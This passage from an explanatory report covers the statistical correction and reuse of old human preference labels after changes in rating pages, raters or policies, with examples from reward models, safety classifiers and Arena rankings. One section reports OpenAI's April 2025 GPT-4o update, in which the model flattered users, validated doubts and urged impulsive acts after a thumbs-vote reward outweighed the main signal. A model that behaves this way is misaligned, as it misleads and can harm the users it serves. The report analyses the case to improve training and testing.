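A developer may also want to use the archive to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer the longer answer. It can relabel a small random sample of the archive on the new page and use the differences to correct the archive's average. This correction covers changes in the page, the raters and the norms together, so the developer doesn't need fresh votes on the old page.

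*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) sets out a method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here the old labels take the place of the predictions. With a refinement from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the average of the new labels in the sample, $\bar f_n$ is the average of the old labels in the same sample, and $\bar f_N$ is their average in the whole archive. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the old labels count. The original method sets it to 1, while the refinement chooses it from the data. Survey statisticians have long used equivalent formulas, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*.

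In a hypothetical archive of 50,000 pairs with one vote each, the longer answer wins 62% of the time. The developer relabels 1,000 pairs chosen at random. In this sample, the longer answer wins 61% of the old votes and 55% of the new ones, and the old and new votes disagree on 33% of pairs.

| Method | Weight on old labels | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive without correction | – | 62% | 0.2 points |
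| New labels only | 0 | 55% | 1.6 points |
| Original correction | 1 | 56% | 1.8 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 0.33 | 55.3% | 1.5 points |

The uncorrected figure is very precise but probably wrong by several points. The original correction is less precise than using the new labels alone, because single votes are so noisy. The best weight is only slightly better than using the new labels alone.

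*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the fraction of new labels a large archive can save is about the square of the correlation between old and new labels. In this example the correlation is 0.33, so the developer saves about 11% and still needs nearly 900 new labels to match the precision of 1,000 without the archive. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half.

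The archive helps more if it has several votes per pair. If it had enough votes to estimate each pair's $p$ almost exactly, the saving in this example would rise to about 25%. A good reward model trained on the old labels might achieve a similar saving, because its predictions average over many votes.

### Relabelling some pairs more than others

A purely random sample may contain too few of the pairs that interest the developer most. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows different sampling rates. For example, the developer could relabel 20% of pairs with a table and 2% of the others. It then calculates a corrected value for every pair:

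$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the new label, and $g_i$ is a prediction of it based on the old label and other features. $R_i$ is 1 if the developer relabelled the pair and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the pair's chance of being relabelled.

Suppose the predicted probability that A wins is 0.7 and the pair had a 10% chance of being selected for relabeling. If the developer didn't relabel the pair, its value stays at 0.7. If the developer relabeled it and the new rater chose B, the value is 0.7 + 10 × (0 − 0.7) = −6.3. That makes no sense as a label for one pair, but the average over many pairs is right, even if the predictions are poor. The developer can use the values in a regression, for example to test whether people prefer long answers more in some languages than in others.

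Egami and colleagues show why correction matters even when the old labels look good. In a simulation where 90% of the cheap labels were correct, 95% confidence intervals contained the true regression result only 40% of the time. Collecting more cheap labels would not have helped, because their errors were related to the features under study.

### When the correction fails

The method of Egami and colleagues requires every pair to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for relabeling. A developer that relabels only recent pairs, or only those a classifier is unsure about, learns nothing about how the labels would change for the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the chance of having a trusted label depends on the unknown label itself, every method tested gives biased results, including using only the trusted labels. This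 could happen if raters were allowed to skip pairs and tended to skip those they found offensive.

Song and colleagues also warn against using the same labels both to train the predictor and to correct it. Doing so makes the predictor look more accurate than it is and makes the margins of error too small. A developer can avoid this by splitting the relabelled pairs into groups and predicting each group's labels with a model trained on the other groups.

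Very small samples cause a different problem, because the developer has to estimate the weight $\lambda$ from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues prove that the refined method beats new labels alone only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of new labels. The developer needs only 12 new labels if the correlation is 0.33, but more than 100 if it is 0.1. For a rare language in which the old labels barely predict the new ones, the developer may do better to ignore the archive.

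The correction also applies only to the population that the developer sampled. Relabelling pairs from a 2024 archive shows how today's raters would judge those pairs on the new page, but not how they would judge answers from a model released next year. Egami and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases.

Finally, the new labels may not measure what the developer wants to know. Each new vote is a fair sample of how raters vote on the new page, but even a large set of ordinary votes could give the wrong answer about what experts would decide after careful review. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, handle this with a second correction. Experts review a random part of the relabelled sample. The developer uses their decisions to correct the ordinary votes, then uses the corrected votes to correct the archive. In the paper's experiments, typical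 errors were 10–17% smaller than with the expert decisions alone, provided that the ordinary votes helped predict the experts' decisions.

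## Which old labels can be reused, and for what?

A bridging study can show how much labels have shifted, but the same shift can make old labels unsuitable for one purpose and barely affect another. This table groups instrument changes by how the developer wants to use the old labels. Its entries are inferred from the methods and experiments described so far, because nobody has tested every combination on feedback data.

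| Use of the labels | Mostly harmless | Possible to adjust for | Needs relabelling or a new series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model | A shift that affects both answers equally | A shift tied to a known feature, such as tables | A new question, or a large shift with no known cause |
| Training a safety classifier | A rearranged page | A general change in strictness; merged categories | A moved boundary or a new category |
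| Setting the classifier's threshold | Very little | A general change in strictness | A new policy, or labels that now cover the reasoning trace too |
| Tracking models over time | A new scoring rule, if the raw votes survive | A jump measured in a parallel run | A new task or construct |
| Studying what people prefer | A new way of counting raw votes | A different mix of raters, if their backgrounds are on record | New aids or a different question |

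### Training a reward model

Reward models tolerate more than the other uses do, because training averages over many noisy votes. If the old page displayed tables badly, the developer can train on old and new labels together and give the old ones an extra term:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma t)}}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if only A contains a table, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. For labels from the new page, $t$ is always 0. After training, the developer drops $\gamma$ and keeps the scores $r$, so the model still learns about accuracy and tone from the old labels. Some pairs with tables need labels from both pages. Otherwise, $\gamma$ will also include any real difference between old and new tables.

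The best evidence on how much the rating format matters for training comes from *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), although its rater was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The rater scored answers to the same prompts in six formats. The researchers built pairs from the scores and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. They measured the trained model's performance as its average score on five benchmarks, out of 100.

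| How the rater judged the answers | Average after training |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One answer at a time, minimal instructions | 43.45 |
| Two at a time, minimal instructions | 41.47 |
| Two at a time, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two at a time, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two at a time, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two at a time, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

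Even the worst format produced two-thirds of the gain that the best one did, so a developer with old labels in a poor format would lose a lot by throwing them away. But each model was trained on only one format, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer mixes formats.

He and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers. Better annotation added 1.78 points, better prompts 1.07 and better pairs of answers 2.46. They recommend pairs whose scores differ moderately (by two or three points on a scale of 0 to 9) and, separately, high-quality answers. Many pairs from several years ago probably contain at least one answer that looks weak today, so they may now be less useful for training even if their labels are still right.

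Several teams have used models to relabel old public data. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disputed, which were 25% of the Helpful-Harmless data and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. For both datasets, models trained with the flipped labels improved more than models trained with the original ones.

Flipping a quarter of the labels is less drastic than it sounds because single votes are very noisy. If two raters agree on 63% of pairs, as the Anthropic team reported for its annotators, at least about 24% of single votes must differ from the majority choice. Even if the instrument hadn't changed, the predictions of a model that had learned the majority view perfectly would differ from that many labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model often scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one in public datasets, including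 UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, but these disagreements likewise don't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

In the largest relabelling project, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people checked some labels under strict guidelines, and language models labelled others, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In the second stage, they kept an existing label without a new check if their reward model confidently agreed with it. They trained the final models on 26 million pairs.

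The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. The amount of data and the underlying models changed along with the labels, so the whole gain can't be attributed to relabelling. However, Liu and colleagues report from separate tests that both careful curation and scale helped.

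Scoring answers individually had worked better in other research, but they collected comparisons because they considered it impractical to hold people and language models to a shared standard.

### A new signal can weaken an old one

A developer can also keep its old labels unchanged and add a new kind. OpenAI did this when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It had to withdraw the update within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

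OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". An invented example shows how this can happen when training adds up weighted signals:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% |
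|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The main signal always favours the honest answer by the same amount, but training rewards flattery once the thumbs signal has more than about 36% of the weight. OpenAI's account gives no actual weights and presents the explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. That is a good reason to test the full new combination against the full old one, as statistical offices do with a redesigned survey.

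OpenAI ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. But the trial relied on thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' votes reward flattery, a test based on the same kind of votes is unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The rollout finished on April 25, and the company began a full rollback on April 28. A developer that adds a new type of label should therefore keep a test whose labels come from a different source.

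### Training a safety classifier and setting its threshold

A safety classifier typically gives each response a score, and the developer blocks everything above a threshold. Old labels may still be good enough to train the classifier to rank responses from better to worse, but a threshold set with them may be in the wrong place. The tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues is consistent with this, since the choice of test labels mattered more than the choice of training labels.

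Suppose a new page doubles the odds that raters will call a response harmful. A response that 33% of raters would have marked harmful on the old page now gets marked by 50%. If the developer wants to block whatever most raters consider harmful, it can keep the old classifier without retraining it and lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

Finding the right threshold requires new labels. If the false alarm rate measured on 1,000 responses that raters have marked as safe on the new page is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 responses, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. If strictness has changed by different amounts in different categories or languages, each category or language needs its own sample.

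Some changes to the form may not matter much. Eckman and colleagues describe a labelling experiment in which half the labellers could answer "don't know". Fewer than 3% of them did, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. This suggests that adding the option disrupts some labelling tasks less than it disrupts opinion surveys, though one experiment isn't enough to show that this holds for feedback data.

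A new policy is harder to handle because it changes which responses count as harmful, so the developer has to relabel whatever the new rules might affect. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) offers a cheap way to do this. For each prompt and pair of answers in the Helpful-Harmless data, a model picked the five most relevant safety rules, and the researchers relabelled the pair by those rules. Reward models trained on the new labels usually did better on the safety questions of a standard benchmark than those trained on the human labels.

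Each result is an average of only two training runs. The results also don't show that the original raters were mistaken, because the Anthropic team had mostly let them interpret "harmless" as they saw fit. The relabelled data fit the benchmark's definition of safety better, which is useful for a developer who accepts that definition.

### How Arena kept its rankings going

Arena has collected votes on chatbots since 2023. In June of that year, an automatic update replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a newer one, and Arena retired the old version. People later wondered whether the old version had scored well because different people were voting then, or because it had never faced newer rivals. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the team brought it back and collected 1,000 new votes, including some against its replacement, and that its win rate held up.

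This was a small bridging study, with one old model as the anchor. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error for a win rate is about 3 points, so the team could rule out only a large drift. The study worked only because OpenAI could still supply the old model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena made its rankings unreliable by retiring many models without notice. Since July 2025 Arena has given more weight to battles between models that appear less often, partly because retired models can't collect more votes. This evens out the counts but doesn't replace the missing comparisons.

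In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, launched a new interface that let people continue a conversation after voting. A new pair of models answered the next question, with the winning answer as context for both. About 30% of the votes in the new interface came from these follow-up rounds. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that including those votes lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the earlier answers had come from another Gemini model. A convenience feature can therefore favour some companies' models over others.

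LMArena kept both kinds of vote in one ranking. But it recorded each vote's position in the conversation and published these positions with 140,000 conversations, so anyone who wants to reduce the effect of the new interface can use only the first vote from each conversation.

The same analysis fixed Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1,114 in every period. LMArena says this makes scores comparable over time, but that is true only if Mixtral's appeal relative to other models doesn't change. If voters tire of its style and it drops 20 points relative to every other model, the chart will show the others rising by 20. Several anchor models with different styles would make such drift easier to notice.

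The share of prompts that counted as "instruction following" also fell, mainly because LMArena had replaced the model that sorted prompts into categories. On a small test set, the old model found 89% of such prompts, but only 57% of its flags were correct. The new one found 70%, and 89% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that the old model would flag about 1.6 times as many prompts as it should and the new one about 0.8 times as many, so the measured share would roughly halve even if users kept sending the same prompts. A developer that replaces its safety classifier could see the same kind of false trend.

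LMArena started its coding ranking from scratch. Its post *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* announced a new site where models act as agents, creating and editing files until they have a working application. The company merged no votes from the earlier WebDev Arena because the scoring systems and environments differed, but it left the old ranking online for the time being as a historical record. This seems right, because the task had changed and no correction to the old votes could show how well those models would work as agents.

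Arena took a middle course with the votes from its mid-chat battles in 2026. It collected votes for about two months before counting any, during which it found the two biases described in the first section. It then began gradually adding the earlier votes to the rankings and warned that scores might shift slightly.

Where Arena has stored whole sessions, it can recalculate old scores under a new definition. In September and October 2026 it redefined two measures of how agents behave. The first, "Bash Recovery", counted how many turns a model took to recover from a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. Arena renamed it "Bash Reliability" and now counts failures per command. The second, "Steerability", kept its name, so readers could easily compare old and new scores from different reports by mistake. Arena promised to publish recalculated scores for the older data on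 both measures.

### Studying what people prefer

Relabelled data may train a better model, but they are poor evidence of what people think. After a model has flipped a quarter of the Helpful-Harmless labels, the dataset reflects the model's judgment as well as the raters'. Researchers who study preferences need the original votes, including the inconsistent ones.

Reusing old labels also requires more than a record of which answer won. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. If a dataset records only "A wins", that preference looks the same as one that holds in every context. Removing inconsistent raters can also change whose views the data represent, so marking doubtful ratings is safer than deleting them.

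In ordinary Arena battles, people can say that both answers are bad. In mid-chat battles, Arena drops the vote if the user skips, so only choices between A and B remain. These votes can still be used to rank two models, where this hardly matters, but anyone counting how often people dislike both answers would have to leave them out.

A different mix of raters is easier to correct for than a new rating aid. If a new interface attracts younger people, a researcher can give their votes less weight, provided that the dataset records age and enough older people still take part. Weighting cannot correct for an aid that everyone on the new page can see.

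### Four strategies

Developers who keep the old instrument so that results stay comparable assume that raters can still judge the answers without help. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain an error, and raters notice half of them. The recorded error rate is 10%. If the next model makes just as many errors but subtler ones, and raters notice only a quarter, the recorded rate drops to 5%, although the instrument is the same and the true rate is still 20%.

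The best argument for switching completely is that unaided votes alone would be a poor guide to accuracy. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. In July 2026 it introduced a score based on automated checks of more than 2 million claims, and found only a weak positive relationship between a model's factual accuracy and how often people prefer it.

However, a full switch makes sense only if the new aids help with everything the labels measure and nobody will need to compare new results with old ones. Developers can't learn which tone people like from better fact-checking. And in the Google DeepMind experiment, raters who saw an AI assistant's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided raters on the claims the assistant got wrong. Arena didn't make a full switch either. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the factual ranking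 as an optional setting, which is off by default and gives factual accuracy 25% of the weight when turned on.

Others would pool everything and trust volume to outweigh inconsistency. Volume removes random error but not a consistent bias. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer an answer with a table. It has a huge archive, in which the rate is off by some fixed amount, and a smaller set of new votes. The typical error of $n$ new votes is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so pooling them with the archive helps only if the archive's bias is smaller than that:

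| New votes | Largest bias at which pooling still helps |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points |
| 2,500 | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points |

Adding more old votes would not change these limits. Pooling is therefore most useful where the developer has few new votes, as with rare languages and topics. Giving the old votes less weight, as in the previous section, is better than pooling them at full weight or discarding them.

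Training experiments are also evidence against relying on volume alone. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on 20,000 human-labelled examples from HelpSteer2 was better than one trained on 240,000 examples from UltraFeedback labelled by GPT models. The two datasets have different prompts and answers, so the labels may not be the only reason. Liu and colleagues, who had the largest pool, left out 14 million of their 40 million pairs.

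The remaining strategy is to keep a small frozen series running alongside an instrument that improves, as NAEP does with its trend test. This seems the best of the four strategies for tracking models, because a disagreement between the two series can reveal a problem in either. If raters find more errors each round with the new instrument but fewer with the frozen one, models may be making errors that unaided raters miss. The developer must be able to keep the old page running and staff it with people who haven't picked up new habits from the aids.

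A small series can detect only large changes. If raters judge 2,000 responses per round and mark about 20% as harmful, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3.5 percentage points between two rounds. With 500 responses per round, the same chance requires a change of about 7 points. If the old question loses its original meaning, as "layoff" did in the American unemployment survey, the frozen series will keep repeating a question that no longer measures the same thing.

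### What to record

All of these options depend on what the developer stored at the time.

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| A working copy or screenshots of every page version, with the full instructions | Restoring the old page for a parallel run |
| The rater's raw answer, including ties, skips and comments | Applying a new scoring rule |
| A code for each rater, with training and relevant background | Separating strict raters from strict pages |
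| The date, the order of items and the position of each answer | Checking for fatigue, drift and position bias |
| The full prompt, earlier conversation, answers and reasoning traces, and which of these the rater could see | Rating the same material again |
| Exact versions of models, probes and classifiers, with thresholds and raw readings | Recomputing scores and readings |

A product name is not enough to identify a model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. A label with the model recorded only as "GPT-4o" could refer to the sycophantic version or to the one that replaced it. For a probe, the developer also needs the model's weights or its saved activations, as explained earlier.

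The term "human label" can be just as vague. Liu and colleagues let the people who checked labels use search engines and language models, and required them to use a search engine for fact-checking. They call this human annotation, which is reasonable because a person made the final decision. But someone who later pools these labels with labels made without such tools will want to know which tools each rater used.

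The order of items matters because raters' labelling changes as they work. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which labellers became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive the further they got through the task. They also recommend keeping what survey researchers call paradata, such as the time spent on each screen, the device and mouse movements, which can expose careless work. They warn that this raises privacy concerns, so a developer should store rater codes apart from names and tell raters what it collects.

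Besides the repeat ratings described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues call for equivalent items with different wordings, to test the effect of wording. A developer has to plan both before collection starts because it can't create them afterwards.

A developer that removes, flips or reweights labels should keep the originals and record the date, the rule and the reason for the change. LMSYS could adjust old votes for length and formatting without collecting new ones because it had kept the answers. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes cast since July 1. The changelog gives no reason, so anyone who holds the earlier votes can't tell from that entry whether those votes are faulty.
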